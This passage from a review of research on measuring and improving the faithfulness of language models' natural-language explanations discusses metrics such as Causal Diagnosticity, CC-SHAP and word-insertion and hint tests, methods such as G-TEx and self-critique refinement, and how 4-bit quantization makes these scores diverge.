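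Filler Tokens may succeed for a simple reason. "Berlin" and "London" have the same number of letters, so the dots that replace the two explanations are identical. The comparison then depends only on which explanation makes "No" more probable. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the models by stating the new fact in the prompt, and an explanation that repeats the prompt could easily raise the probability a model gives its answer. The metric may therefore detect agreement with the prompt, which is not necessarily the reason for the answer.

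Their check on the edits supports this. They tested whether the model assigned a higher probability to the text of the matching explanation than to the text of the other one. On fact-checking it did almost every time, so comparing the two probabilities would have beaten every metric in the table. When they changed the Qwen model's weights instead of its prompt, the differences in diagnosticity were mostly not significant, but the edits themselves worked far less well on fact-checking.

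Scoring details also matter a great deal. With Qwen on fact-checking, Filler Tokens scored 0.828 when it used the size of the fall in probability, but 0.500 when it recorded only whether the answer changed. With Gemma on fact-checking, Filler Tokens scored 0.280 in the first version of Zaman and Srivastava's paper and 0.893 in the published version. They note that the results depend heavily on whether a metric counts any change in probability or only falls.

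Causal Diagnosticity can't assess word-insertion tests, because these require the model to write a new explanation after each insertion. This gap matters because researchers often use those tests to judge attempts to make explanations more faithful.

### Guiding explanations with important words

If an explanation leaves out the words that mattered, one remedy is to find those words and pass them to the generator. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, built this into T5 and BART, two encoder-decoder models. Their system, G-TEx, works in four steps:

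1. Train a model to predict only the label.
2. Use its attention weights to find the most important words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases. Each pair has one part in the premise and one in the hypothesis.
3. Turn these into a graph in which each token is a node and lines connect the important ones.
4. Add a layer to the encoder that passes information along these lines, then train the whole model to produce a label and an explanation.

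G-TEx improved faithfulness by up to 12.18% over the baselines on e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE. Sun, a co-author, says this was measured with the word-insertion test. Its explanations were also more similar to human ones, and human raters found them less redundant. Pairs of words or phrases helped more when the task depended on how two parts of the input relate, as in NLI.

The important words come from the model trained in the first step, but the final label comes from the model trained in the fourth, and the two models may rely on different words. The graph also influences the final label, which could reduce this difference, but the training loss still doesn't reward explanations that give the real reason for the label.

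Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, refine explanations without the extra layer or the training. A model answers, explains its answer, then rewrites the explanation in response to feedback, for up to three rounds. The feedback is either the model's own critique or a list of the five input words that mattered most for the answer. The researchers found these words by asking the model, reading its attention weights, or using gradients.

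With attention or gradients, a word's importance is the sum of the absolute contributions of its tokens to each token of the answer. If "blue" contributes 0.3 to the first token of the answer and −0.2 to the second, its importance is 0.5. Without absolute values it would be 0.1, because the two contributions would partly cancel.

Wang and Atanasova tested four models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on 1,000 items from each of e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE, with 20 insertions per item. The explanations initially left out 54.81% of the insertions that had changed the label, and 36.02% after three rounds of attention-based feedback.

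Wang and Atanasova conclude that models can refine their explanations to reflect their reasoning better. But their best result is weak evidence that models have access to their own reasons, because a program extracted the important words from the attention weights and gave them to the model. The result is stronger evidence that models can use such information when given it.

The feedback also makes the word-insertion test easier to pass, because it lists the words the model should discuss. If the inserted word is on the list, the model can pass by mentioning it, even if it misstates the word's role. Giving the model five random words would show how much of the gain comes from extra mentions alone.

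Sun describes several newer methods. Kong and colleagues (2026) have the model revise its explanation using feedback tied to its verdict. Alon and colleagues (2026) use importance scores to adjust the attention heads directly while the model writes. Admoni and colleagues (2026) train models on contrasts between faithful and unfaithful explanations. Sun's own system, CLUE, uses agreements and conflicts between parts of the input to guide explanations of why a model is uncertain.

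### When a better score doesn't transfer

All these methods need a way to decide which explanations are more faithful, but the available measures are indirect. Sun, citing Admoni and colleagues, warns that a better score on such a measure doesn't guarantee that the explanation matches the model's computation.

Sun and co-authors tested for this problem in chain-of-thought reasoning with a framework called FaithMATE. They trained models to improve on one faithfulness metric and then measured them on others. Some of the metrics check whether altering the written reasoning changes the answer, and another checks whether removing the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's parameters does. Gains on one metric of the first kind did not consistently carry over to others of that kind, and the relation between the two kinds was asymmetric.

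If all the metrics measured the same property well, gains on one should usually carry over to the others. Sun concludes that they measure different aspects of faithfulness. Some may also measure side effects of the test. In recent work Sun cites, removing irrelevant or shuffled content from a model's parameters also changed its score substantially.

### Scores after compression

Quantizing a model is another way to see how the metrics behave. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, which saves memory but changes each weight slightly. It therefore resembles the noise test of Wiegreffe and colleagues, except that it disturbs the weights instead of the input.

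In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) compressed six Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to 4 or 8 bits, using three methods. The models reasoned step by step before answering. On average, the share of explanations that passed a test with biasing hints fell by 3.4%, and CC-SHAP fell by 0.05. Some individual models changed much more, as the e-SNLI results show.

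| Model | Compression | Passed the hint test | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | none | 90.0% | 0.819 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPTQ, 4 bits | 41.8% | 0.895 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | none | 95.6% | 0.876 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | GPTQ, 4 bits | 96.4% | 0.875 |
| Llama 3 70B | none | 87.0% | 0.741 |
| Llama 3 70B | AWQ | 88.6% | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | bitsandbytes, 4 bits | 83.4% | 0.278 |

For Qwen 14B, 4-bit GPTQ more than halved the pass rate on the hint test but raised CC-SHAP. On a set of health claims, the pass rate also fell, from 94.3% to 49.4%, while CC-SHAP rose from 0.804 to 0.900. For Llama 70B with AWQ, the pass rate rose slightly while CC-SHAP fell sharply. Developers who checked only one score could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which one they chose.

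The metrics can also disagree about uncompressed models. On ECQA, Qwen 7B passed the hint test 87.2% of the time but had a CC-SHAP score of only 0.039, while Llama 8B passed 61.6% of the time and scored 0.946. Part of the disagreement may arise because the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava found that many of the explanations that failed the hint test, and more than half for some models, passed other metrics.

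Other measures of explanation quality showed little sign of the collapse in Qwen 14B. On e-SNLI, its score from TIGERScore, a model that detects errors in generated text, was −0.25 both before and after compression with 4-bit GPTQ. Across the study, and especially for larger models, falls in task accuracy were weakly or even negatively correlated with falls in explanation quality. By the logic of the noise test, this would be evidence against a shared process. But most of the changes were small, and Wang and colleagues measured quality by errors in the text and similarity to human explanations, so a link between the underlying computations could easily have gone unnoticed.
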